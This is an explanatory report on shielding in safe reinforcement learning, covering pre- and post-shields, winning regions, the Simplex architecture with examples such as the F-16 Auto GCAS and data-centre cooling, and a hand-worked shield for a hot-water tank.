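# Shielded Baselines in Safe Reinforcement Learning: Why Simple, Inspectable Filters Come Before Learned Safety Methods

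## What is a shielded baseline?

A shielded baseline is an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent with a shield, a fixed safety check whose rules a person can read and verify one by one. It is the reference for judging any more elaborate safety method that engineers add later. The term is not standard, though researchers do speak of "shielded reinforcement learning." The advice to build the simple version first is an argument drawn from several literatures, not an established rule.

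Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each action, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation of the new situation and a number called the reward. This is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

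*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, uses a delivery drone on a city map as its running example. The states are grid cells, and the actions are flights north, east, south or west. A south-west wind makes the outcome uncertain. Cell 4A lies just west of a building at 5A and 5B. A drone that flies north from 4A reaches 4B with probability p and drifts into the building at 5B with probability 1 − p.

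At the start the agent does not know p, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In a board game or a simulator, a bad trial wastes a little computing time. On a physical system, it can cause an accident. A drone learning how wind affects its flight may hit a wall or a person below. Könighofer and colleagues point out that even after training, when the agent has stopped exploring and only makes the best decisions it has found, there is no guarantee that it will avoid an unsafe one.

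### Three families of safe reinforcement learning

The review divides the remedies into three families: shaping the reward, constraining a cost, and shielding.

In reward shaping, the designer subtracts points for unsafe behaviour so that the agent learns to avoid it. This needs no extra components, but the agent has to incur the penalty to learn from it, and other rewards can outweigh the penalty. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. Without a shield, the agent ended up with a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, so its reward was not evidence that it was safe.

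A constrained Markov decision process separates safety from reward. The environment returns a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost below a set limit. Many learned safety methods start from this formulation.

Shielding blocks unsafe actions at the moment of decision and leaves the reward unchanged. It needs some model of the environment in advance to determine which actions are unsafe before any agent has tried them. A shielded agent can also have a shaped reward.

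Other authors classify safe reinforcement learning methods differently. The lecture slides of Alechina and Logan, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, follow a 2022 division into constrained optimisation, probabilistic model-based methods and provably safe methods, and place shields in the last group. Under either classification, shielding differs from the other methods because it can stop the agent from taking an unsafe action even when the agent's policy favours it.

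### Before the agent or after it

Shields came to reinforcement learning from work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to their surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) described two places to put a shield in the learning loop.

Suppose that flying east would bring the drone too close to a building. A shield placed before the agent removes "east" from the list of actions, and the agent picks from the rest. Engineers call this a pre-shield, and the technique masking. A shield placed after the agent, called a post-shield, lets the agent choose from the full list and then checks the choice. It allows north but replaces east with a safe action, a technique called replacement. An intervention is any instance of a shield changing or forbidding what the agent would have done.

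Pranger and Könighofer write both versions in terms of one quantity. The risk of an action in a state is the probability of eventually reaching a forbidden state if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. With a tolerated risk δ, the two shields are:

- pre-shield: in state s, offer every action whose risk is at most δ;
- post-shield: if the chosen action a has a risk of at most δ, execute a; otherwise execute f(s, a).

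The designer chooses the function f. It might always return the same action, such as braking, or it might return the action with the lowest risk or the safe action that the agent rates highest. Both shields use the same table of risks and accept the same actions, but they differ in who picks the alternative.

Designers often choose where to place the shield based on convenience. Masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, and several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, including one whose policy is already frozen. Continuous actions, such as a thrust or a steering angle, can't be struck from a list. For these, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, describes projection, in which the filter changes the command to a safe one, typically the nearest. In systems with continuous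 actions, the filter is usually called a "safety filter" rather than a "shield".

### States that are already lost

A check that looked only one move ahead would come too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened and no sensor could detect a fault. If it brakes after that point, it goes over the edge even though its brakes work.

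The drone in cell 4A is in the same position. It has not crashed, but if a gust may carry it north-east at any moment, flying either north or east can end in a collision with the building. Könighofer and colleagues call a state dangerous if the environment could force a crash whatever the agent does, and unsafe only if the violation has already occurred. On their map, the dangerous region extends several cells from the wall and includes cells from which the wind needs three moves to force a collision. A shield that blocked only the last move before the collision would have no safe alternative to offer.

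The states that remain after removing the unsafe and dangerous ones form the safe set. From each of them, some choice of actions avoids every forbidden state forever, whatever the environment does. Game theorists call this set the winning region, and control engineers call it a controlled-invariant set. Every state in the set has at least one action that is sure to keep the system inside it. Computing the set already accounts for later steps, so the shield only needs to check at each step whether the proposed action is sure to keep the system inside. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe this as a local mechanism that guarantees global safety, provided that the system starts in a safe state and, as with all shield guarantees, that the model is right.

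A shield with absolute guarantees excludes an action if some behaviour of the environment that the model allows could then force a violation. Alechina and Logan present this construction in their slides, taking it from Alshiekh and colleagues. Earlier in the slides, they describe a looser test, in which a shield should exclude an action only if it "must" lead to an unsafe state. Read literally, that would let the drone fly into 4A, since the wind might stay calm.

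In most states of a well-designed task, every action may be acceptable, so a shield need not interfere all the time. It blocks actions in the states that *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty, et al., 2026) calls critical, where some actions are acceptable and others are not. A shield is permissive if it blocks few safe actions, and the most permissive correct shield blocks no safe actions.

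### Every run, or the average run

If a shield's guarantee is absolute, it covers every run that the model allows, including runs in the first minute of training, when the policy is close to random, and the run with the worst possible wind.

A constraint on expected cost is different because it limits only the average. If the budget is 0.01 collisions per flight, a policy that averages ten collisions per thousand flights satisfies the constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint limits the expected accumulated cost and does not guarantee that each trajectory stays within the budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter formulation, in which the total cost must stay under the threshold with probability 1.

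A constraint on an average can also limit a probability, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. For a run of T + 1 steps and a tolerated risk δ, each step in an unsafe state adds 1 − δ/(T + 1) to a total, and each step in a safe state subtracts δ/(T + 1). The total for the run is then the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If a policy's expected total is zero or less, it spends at most δ steps in unsafe states on average, and the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that average. (Discounting adds a small error, which vanishes as γ approaches 1.) The converse does not hold, because a policy that very rarely enters unsafe states but stays in them for a long time when it does can meet the limit on probability and still violate the constraint on the expected total. Even when the conversion works, it limits the share of runs that become unsafe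 but does not rule them out.

Shields differ in what they guarantee. Where wind or faulty sensors make absolute safety unattainable, designers use probabilistic shields, which tolerate some risk over a fixed number of steps. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a 10 percent limit on the chance of disaster. At each step the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which has a 10 percent chance of causing disaster. Their shield allows an action if the agent could take it and still keep the risk from that step onward within the limit. It ignores risks the agent has already run, so it allows B at every step. An agent that takes B four times meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent, even with the shield active. The review acknowledges this as a drawback of using a simple rule, and Heck and colleagues confirm that standard probabilistic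 shields do not guarantee the limit in their specification. A 10 percent threshold in a shield's configuration file therefore applies to each decision separately and should not be read as the accident rate.

### What makes a filter inspectable

Some shields are too hard to understand to serve as a baseline. Software usually generates a shield and stores it as a lookup table of the allowed actions for each state. Rieder and colleagues observe that people find such a table almost as hard to understand as the neural network it constrains. Even with a proof that the table is correct, a reader cannot tell why it allows a lane change in one state but not in another.

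An inspectable filter, in the sense that matters for a baseline, has few rules, a stated model, and decisions that an engineer can replay.

"Few rules" means few enough for one person to read them all. Rieder and colleagues measured how quickly a shield outgrows this limit in a simulated highway task. With two lanes and a fixed speed, the shield's table had 358 entries, and an exactly equivalent decision tree had 7 nodes. With three lanes and a variable speed, the table grew to 232,216 entries and the tree to 555 nodes. To make the larger shield easier to explain, they use a hierarchy in which one 57-node tree sorts situations by risk, and then a local tree, with about 45 nodes on average, gives the actions allowed in the current situation. They measure explainability by the number of nodes and leave a study with human readers to future work. The 7-node tree is plainly readable, but without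 such a study we don't know whether the larger hierarchy is.

A stated model has written assumptions about which states exist, what each action can lead to, and which states are forbidden. In the models that Pranger and Könighofer generate for their grid worlds, walls, movement limits and the chance of slipping appear as named formulas and explicit commands. Outside such purpose-built worlds, a reader also has to inspect the function that translates sensor readings into a state of the model. An error in that function makes the shield apply a correct rule to the wrong situation.

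Replay means that an engineer can take a logged state and a proposed action, run the check again, and get the same verdict with the same reason. Pranger and Könighofer's tool comes close to this because it computes all the risk values once, before training, and stores them. Rieder and colleagues give a good example that can be checked by hand. A car is at position 3 with an obstacle at position 7, and the shield blocks it from holding its speed because that would take it to position 5, from which even braking ends in a collision within two steps.

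A learned safety method learns what is safe from training data. It may be a network that predicts future cost (a cost critic), a learned filter, or a policy trained under a cost constraint. Recovery policies, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents alongside shields, are also learned methods because they learn to step in when the main policy is likely to enter an unsafe state. A learned filter can sit in the same place in the loop as a fixed shield and override actions in the same way, but it still counts as a learned method because its judgement of what is safe comes from training.

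Some methods combine features of shields and learned methods. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a set of allowed actions for each state, but the method keeps revising it as new data arrive. As a baseline, this method counts as learned, because the rules in force late in training are not the ones people could read at the start, and an engineer who wanted to replay a decision would first have to recover the version of the shield in use at the time.

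## Why put a simple checker around a complex learner?

The reason for preferring a filter whose rules stay fixed is older than safe reinforcement learning. Control engineers have long had to use software that they could not fully verify, and one of their answers was to surround it with software that they could. Applied to a learned policy, the argument runs as follows:

1. The checker is far simpler than the learner.
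2. The checker's guarantee does not depend on how the learner works.
3. A known fallback exists, so there is something safe to do when the checker refuses the learner's action.
4. Verification effort should therefore go first to the checker and the fallback.

Any of premises 1 to 3 can be false for a particular system. The conclusion also depends on effort being limited, since a team with unlimited time could verify everything.

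### From sorting to flight control

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 article in *IEEE Software*. He questioned the common belief that software becomes more robust when teams build it in several different ways. His alternative is easiest to follow in a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, which uses sorting as its example.

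A sorting program must put the items in the right order, ideally quickly. Suppose that engineers have a short bubble sort that they have proved correct, but its running time grows with the square of the length of the list. They would rather use a faster program that is too complicated for them to verify. Sha puts the two programs in separate virtual machines. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When the fast program finishes, the component reads through the list once to check the order. A timer limits how long the component waits for the fast program. If the fast program takes too long or gets the order wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

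The output is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that even a person could do the fast sorting. The University of Illinois lecture *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's slides, turns the example into an exam question. Joe knows bubble sort but has a 50 percent chance of writing quick sort correctly. He gets an A for a correct and fast program, a B for a correct but slow one, and an F for an incorrect one. If he submits quick sort alone, he gets an A or an F with equal probability. Adding a check, with bubble sort as the fallback, gets him a B instead of an F when his quick sort is wrong.

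Control is harder to check than sorting because a program often can't tell whether a steering command is right. Sha instead checks whether the command leads to a state from which a simple controller could still recover. If it does, the checker allows the command, even if it is poor.

The Simplex architecture has three parts. A high-performance controller runs the system in normal operation and can be as complex as its designers like. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of seminar slides on the 2001 article, Foo lists neural networks among the technologies this controller might use. A high-assurance controller, built from well-understood classical methods, gives up some performance for stability and simplicity. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the high-assurance controller before recovery becomes impossible. In shielding terms, these three parts are the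 agent, the fallback controller and a post-shield.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software that Boeing developed for it. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha says that the aircraft under its normal controller "should fly within the stability envelope of its secondary controller." He calls the old laws simple because they have low residual complexity, meaning few of their states still need checking. This is a loose use of "simple," since the reason to trust the 747 laws is their decades of use rather than a proof like the one for the bubble sort. A new shield has no service record, so it needs a proof.

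### Reliability, complexity and effort

Sha's 2001 article also contains a model of why a team with a fixed budget should build a simple part at all, instead of spending everything on the complex one. He starts from three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first ones, and all budgets are finite. A formula that fits the first two is

R = e^(−kCt/E),

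where R is the probability that the software runs for a time t without failing, C is its logical complexity (roughly, the number of cases that someone has to check), E is the development effort and k is a constant. The third postulate means that a team building several versions has to divide E among them.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose kt = 1, the complex program has C = 1, and the budget is 10 units of effort.

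- One complex program that receives the whole budget fails with probability 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 percent.
- Three complex programs that share the budget and vote by majority each work with probability e^(−0.3), or 74.1 percent. The vote fails with probability 16.7 percent, even if their faults are independent.
- A simple safety part with C = 0.1 and half the budget fails with probability 1 − e^(−0.02), or 2.0 percent.

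The last figure treats every fault in the simple part as an accident. If an accident requires both the simple part and the complex controller to fail, and they fail independently, the probability drops to about 0.4 percent. But the complex controller now has half the budget and fails in 18.1 percent of missions, so the fallback has to take over more often and performance suffers.

The model also gives "far simpler" a rough meaning. On the pessimistic count, a safety part that receives a fraction f of the effort is more reliable than the single complex program only if its complexity is less than f times as great. For example, a safety part that receives a tenth of the effort must be less than a tenth as complex.

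Sha chose the exponential form because it satisfies his postulates, so the model clarifies his argument but does not test it. The model is also not a case against diversity in general. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) agrees that several versions bring less benefit than their cost suggests, because even a small probability of shared faults removes much of the gain. But City St George's' *Research on Diversity and Software Fault Tolerance at the CSR* treats diversity as essential to defence in depth, which requires that no single trigger breach successive barriers. Nuclear engineers still rely on design diversity to protect against faults common to identical copies, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on an automation system for engineering and operations.

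The two positions are close, because a simple fallback beside a complex controller is itself a diverse design. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this connection for learned components: replicas of the same network can share a design fault, and using a different algorithm or kind of sensor makes shared faults less likely. Sha's model favours putting effort into a part that is both different and simple over three parts that are different and equally complex.

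### The premises applied to learned policies

Learned policies usually satisfy the first premise because they are so hard to check. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that neural networks make errors on inputs unlike their training data, that attackers can fool them with tiny changes to an input, and that the software running them responds after unpredictable delays. Their design treats the network as untrustworthy by definition. A checker has less to do, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that its verification can leave out the performance goals that make the main controller complicated. But a checker can be simpler than a neural network and still be unreadable, which may be true of the three-lane highway shield of Rieder and colleagues.

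The second premise matters more for a learner than for ordinary software because every training update produces a new policy, and a proof about the old policy does not cover the new one. Hobbs and colleagues, who use the aerospace term "runtime assurance" for this kind of monitoring and override, note that engineers do not have to verify the safety mechanism again when the main controller changes.

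*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a reinforcement-learning controller to steer a delivery robot along a sidewalk 2 metres wide. The robot must stay within 1 metre of its path. A switching rule can switch control to a fallback, Regulated Pure Pursuit, an established geometric method that steers towards a point ahead on the path and slows down near obstacles. In simulation, with support from preliminary field tests, the combination maintained safety and performed about as well as existing controllers. The learned policy affects how well the robot drives, but the safety argument depends only on the fallback and the switching rule.

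A guarantee that doesn't depend on the learner's decisions can still fail because of the learner's software. If the learner and the checker share a computer, the learner can use up memory or processor time that the checker needs. Sha therefore asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the designers have assumed. Nesti and colleagues separate the parts with a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides one chip between two isolated operating systems. One runs the network, and the other handles the sensors, actuators, monitor and backup controller. They tested the design on a rover and on a Furuta pendulum, in which a rotating arm has to keep a pole upright, and report that the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned part.

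The third premise is easy to satisfy when the system can stop. Hobbs and colleagues observe that ground vehicles and aircraft that take off vertically can come to rest in a safe location. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot, but it can fly a safe circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. The pendulum has no resting position that meets its requirement, so its fallback has to be another working controller. In each case, the fallback must also work from whatever state the learner leaves the system in. If nobody knows a safe response to a situation, the checker can detect the danger but has nothing to switch to.

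Aviation offers a precedent for concentrating effort on the simpler component. Sha describes an autopilot that engineers certify to Level A, the strictest level of an aviation software standard, while the more complex guidance system that sends it commands reaches only Level C. Similarly, the runtime layer in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) is meant to limit the learned controller's authority, not to make that controller fully verifiable. The learned controller still has to be built carefully. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance adds to confidence in the main controller and does not replace it. The calculation above supports this, because a carelessly built controller triggers the fallback more often, and every takeover is another chance for the fallback to fail.

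### An aircraft that pulls up by itself

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

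Auto GCAS has the structure of Simplex, with the pilot in place of the high-performance controller and a single manoeuvre, roll level and pull up, as the fallback. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it with Lockheed Martin and NASA because flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Before the system entered service, a test team flew 141 hours and performed about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

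AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16. The number of people saved has already passed that forecast.

These counts are good evidence that an automatic override can work in service for years on a system where errors can be fatal. They don't give the system's failure rate, because they leave out unnecessary pull-ups and any crashes the system failed to prevent. AFRL's statement that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of such fatal accidents is a developer's estimate.

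A pilot is also a poor substitute for a learner. Pilots rarely fly towards the ground by mistake, so Auto GCAS seldom has to act. A reinforcement-learning agent early in training may propose unsafe actions constantly, so its checker would have to act far more often and in stranger states. Auto GCAS is also not a small checker. AFRL says it uses satellite positioning, a digital terrain database and "complex algorithms" to start the recovery at the last instant. The example therefore supports the premises about independence and the fallback better than the premise that the checker is simple.

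### A learned controller inside fixed limits

Google's data centre cooling is a case where the main controller is learned. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to operators, who decided whether to use them. In 2018, they let it control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the process from the developer's side, and MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported the change at the time.

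Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system picks those that should use the least energy while meeting safety constraints written by the data centre's operators. The local control system then checks the chosen actions against its own constraints before carrying them out. If the learned controller violates a constraint, the system switches to a neutral state. Operators can also take back control at any time, in which case the ordinary on-site rules take over.

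Gamble and Gao report a 12 percent improvement at launch over the period before automatic control, rising to around 30 percent after nine months. They say Google deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. MIT Technology Review gives savings of around 40 percent for the earlier recommendation system. The two figures may not share a baseline, so the difference between them does not measure the savings lost to the tighter limits.

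The case shows that a learned controller can bring a large benefit while fixed rules restrict it, but it gives little evidence of what the rules prevented. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local check rejected an action, and the check is one of eight safety mechanisms, another of which discards actions in which the system has low confidence. A controller that never proposed anything dangerous would have produced the same record. The system also learns differently from one that explores by trial and error, since its networks, as described, predict energy use. Cooling also allows minutes between decisions, while a robot may have milliseconds.

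### If the simple part is wrong

A short program can contain a false assumption as easily as a long one, and Hobbs and colleagues state that a significant error in the model invalidates the guarantee. A checker's inputs can also be wrong. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory testbed in which small cars sometimes collided and the camera system could misreport their positions. Crenshaw applied Simplex to the camera system, which then identified the cars correctly at least 99 percent of the time in trials. The system also reported its confidence, so other components could stop a car whose position was uncertain.

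People can find errors more easily in the simple part because it has fewer cases to examine and stays the same while they examine it. It can still fail, as it did in 2 percent of missions in the illustrative calculation. Inspection also finds only errors inside the part, so reading every rule in a checker will not reveal that it shares a faulty sensor with the learner. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that a Simplex arrangement does not by itself establish enough independence, and says a safety case must examine shared sensors, power supplies, processors and timing, among other things.

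### If the difficulty has only moved

A second objection is that the checker's threshold may be hard to derive, even if its code is short. Someone has to work out the states from which the fallback can still recover, and that can be harder than writing either controller. Jäger and colleagues note that the usual mathematical tools are difficult to apply and tend to give a region of recoverable states smaller than the true one. Nesti and colleagues could calculate such a region for their pendulum. For their rover they used limits on speed and on distance from obstacles, an approach they recommend where equations that cover the unsafe situations are hard to write. Extra components also bring their own faults. *Design for Validation* warns that functions that manage redundant hardware can greatly increase a system's complexity, and with it the likelihood of serious hidden design flaws.

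Much of this objection is right, but the difficulty moves to an analysis that engineers can do once and reuse for every later policy. The recovery region depends on the physical system and the fallback, and neither changes when the learner trains further. The check can also run quickly. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, a follow-up to the delivery robot work, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) measured an average of 0.028 milliseconds per decision and a worst case of 4.13 milliseconds, which was under 10 percent of the control period.

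The remaining difficulty reduces performance. According to Foo's slides, Sha expected the high-assurance controller to normally have the larger stability region, so it would not restrict the high-performance one. The 2026 follow-up addresses the opposite situation, in which the learner can use only the region that engineers have managed to certify for the fallback. Its method chooses among several fallback controllers depending on the situation, which widens the region but makes the decision module more complex.

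### Does anyone say to build the shield first?

Sha argues for a simple core, but his article compares ways to divide effort and doesn't say which part to build first. Hobbs and colleagues come closer to giving an order. They say runtime assurance lets engineers test new control algorithms on real hardware without compromising safety, which only works if the safety mechanism is in place before the algorithm. The 2025 path tracker by Jäger and colleagues is similarly meant as a safe testbed for planners, including learned ones. Nesti and colleagues say one benefit of their design is that engineers can train a neural controller directly on a physical system.

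All of these put the safety mechanism before the learner, but none recommends building a simple shield before trying a learned safety method, or compares the two orders. That rule is inferred from premises about how much work a shield takes and how easily it can be checked. The Boeing 777 and the data centres fit the rule loosely, since the simple controller was older in both cases, but the engineers did not have to choose which to build first because the 747's control laws and the cooling rules already existed. A team starting with a new robot has to build its simple shield from scratch, and whether that is worth doing first depends partly on how much work a small one takes.

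## How is a small shield built and checked by hand?

Alshiekh and colleagues' hot-water tank example is small enough for one person to work out the shield with pencil and paper. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inflow valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the designers don't know. The agent has to learn when to open and close the valve to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

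The shield for this tank needs the smallest and largest possible flows, but no probabilities and no information about the heater.

### The rule in symbols and in words

Alshiekh and colleagues write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of time steps. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so XX means two steps ahead. Each step lasts one second. The rule has four parts:

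- G(level > 0): the tank is never empty.
- G(level < 100): the tank is never full.
- G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close): if the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for the two steps after that.
- G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open): if the valve is closed at one step and open at the next, it stays open for the two steps after that.

The last two parts each require the valve to hold its position for three seconds, counting the second in which it switches. The XXX terms would be easy to leave out, and the rule would still look reasonable without them. But it would require only a two-second hold, and a shield built from it would let the valve open with up to 95 litres in the tank. If the valve's hardware enforced three seconds, the level could then reach 101 litres.

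The first two parts concern only the present level, but the last two require the shield to track the valve's earlier settings. Rules that depend on past steps are common. In another example from the same paper, a robot on a grid may stand on a bomb for at most two consecutive steps, so its shield has to count the steps it spends there.

### Working out the limits

We measure the level in whole litres, so the safe range is 1 to 99. When the valve is open, at least 1 litre flows in and at most 1 flows out each second, so the level never falls, and it rises by at most 2 litres a second. When the valve is closed, the level never rises, and it falls by at most 1 litre a second. The tank can therefore overflow only while the valve is open and run dry only while it is closed.

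Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres. The level can rise from 93 litres to 99, so the shield must forbid opening the valve above 93. Closing it commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, which can remove 3 litres. The level can drop from 4 litres to 1, so the shield must forbid closing the valve below 4. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two thresholds.

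Once a setting has lasted three seconds, the agent can also choose each second to leave the valve as it is. Alshiekh and colleagues don't state limits for this, but they follow from the same arithmetic. The agent can leave the valve open at up to 97 litres, because the level then reaches at most 99, where the agent can still close it. It can leave the valve closed down to 2 litres, because the level then drops to 1 at worst, where the agent can still open it.

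| Valve now (held for at least 3 seconds) | Proposed action | Allowed if the level is | Worst case | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open | 93 or less | 93 + 3×2 = 99 | Alshiekh and colleagues |
| Open | Close | 4 or more | 4 − 3×1 = 1 | Alshiekh and colleagues |
| Open | Stay open | 97 or less | 97 + 2 = 99 | Added arithmetic |
| Closed | Stay closed | 2 or more | 2 − 1 = 1 | Added arithmetic |

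The shield consists only of the four rows and one timing rule. Until a setting has lasted three seconds, the shield allows the agent only to keep it.

When the valve is free to move, the shield dictates the action in only 12 of the 198 combinations of level and valve position. A closed valve must open at level 1 and stay closed from 94 to 99. An open valve must stay open from 1 to 3 and close at 98 and 99. In all other cases, the agent can choose either setting. Because the valve has only two settings, refusing one leaves only the other, so a pre-shield and a post-shield would have the same effect here.

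### The general algorithm

This shortcut works because each valve setting can push the level past only one of the tank's limits. Most systems lack such a pattern, so engineers use an algorithm that doesn't need one. It treats the problem as a safety game between two players. As *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) defines this game, the players choose actions in turn, their two choices determine the next state, and the player who has to stay safe wins if every state reached is in a given safe set. For the tank, the agent controls the valve and the environment controls the flows.

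The first component is the specification automaton, a small state machine that tracks the history needed to check the rule. For the tank, it has six states plus an error state, which it enters when the rule is broken. In the six states, the valve is closed and free to move, open for one second, open for two seconds, open and free to move, closed for one second, or closed for two seconds. A rule that doesn't depend on history, such as "never hit a wall", needs only one state and the error state.

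The second ingredient is the abstraction, a simplified model of the tank. It divides the level into 100 one-litre bands and lists, for each valve setting, which bands can follow each band. The abstraction must be conservative, which means it must include everything the real tank can do. It may also include things the real tank never does, which makes the shield stricter but not less safe.

The algorithm then pairs every state of the automaton with every state of the abstraction, which here gives 6 × 100 = 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the violations into one error state and add one "paradise" state for behaviour that the model rules out, for a total of 602 states. Reaching paradise counts as a win for the agent because the shield only has to work in tanks that match the model.

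Next, the algorithm works backwards from the violations. It starts with the unsafe states and adds every state from which the environment can force the next step into the set, whatever the agent does. It repeats this with the larger set until a round adds nothing, at which point it has reached a fixed point. For the tank, with levels in whole litres, this takes two rounds and one more to confirm that nothing is left to add:

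| Round | Valve open for 1 second | Valve open for 2 seconds | Valve closed for 1 second | Valve closed for 2 seconds | States added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Levels 98, 99 | Levels 98, 99 | Level 1 | Level 1 | 6 |
| 2 | Levels 96, 97 | None | Level 2 | None | 3 |
| 3 | None | None | None | None | 0 |

In the first-round states, the valve cannot move yet and one more second could cause a violation. In the second-round states, one more second could lead to a first-round state. For example, if the level is 96 and the valve has been open for one second, it must stay open. The level may then reach 98 with the valve required to stay open for another second.

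The third round adds nothing because the agent still has a choice in the states that come before these. At level 94 with a closed valve that is free to move, opening could lead to level 96 with the valve open for one second, which is dangerous. But the valve can stay closed, so the state is safe and the shield only has to remove "open" from that state's list of actions, which gives the limit of 93 again. Similarly, at level 3 with an open valve, closing could lead to level 2 with the valve closed for one second, so the shield removes "close". Alshiekh and colleagues print this part of the game and trace how closing at level 3 can empty the tank in three steps.

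The nine dangerous states and the six at level 0 make 15 lost states out of 600. This count is this report's own calculation, but it fits the paper's remark that most states are winning and a few are not. The other 585 states form the winning region, which is the safe set for this game. The algorithm's last step lists, for each winning state, the actions certain to lead to another winning state.

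Könighofer and colleagues note that the backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second on a desktop computer, though other games can be much larger than the tank's.

The order of moves is easy to misinterpret when rebuilding the shield from the formulas. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues define, the environment moves first in each round and the agent responds. If the environment's move were the flow in the coming second, the agent would know in advance whether any water was about to leave the tank, and it could safely close the valve at level 3 whenever none was. A real controller can't know the coming flow. The paper's explanation rules out this reading because it requires an allowed action to lead to a winning state whatever the next observation is.

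### Why the shield is correct and blocks no more than it must

A short induction proves that the shield works. The system starts in a winning state. Every winning state has at least one action that keeps the system in the winning region whatever the environment does, because the backward search removed any state that lacked one. The shield allows only such actions, so the next state is also winning, and the same argument applies at every later step. No winning state is unsafe, so the system never violates the rule. The agent also always has an allowed action, which Alshiekh and colleagues require of a correct shield. Even an agent that chose the worst allowed action at every step would not empty or overfill the tank.

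A correct shield can still block more actions than it needs to. One that let the valve open only below 50 litres would also be correct, but it would stop the agent from filling the tank at 60. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore prove a second property, minimal interference. If the shield blocks an action, the model allows some sequence of flows that would lead from that action to a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. A real tank could produce that sequence with nonzero probability and still match both the model and everything observed so far. A shield that allowed the action could not guarantee safety in that tank, so every correct shield for the model has to block it.

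The backward search therefore produces the most permissive correct shield for its model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, includes a similar theorem for shields built from the most permissive winning strategy and notes that the original shielding papers used the same construction.

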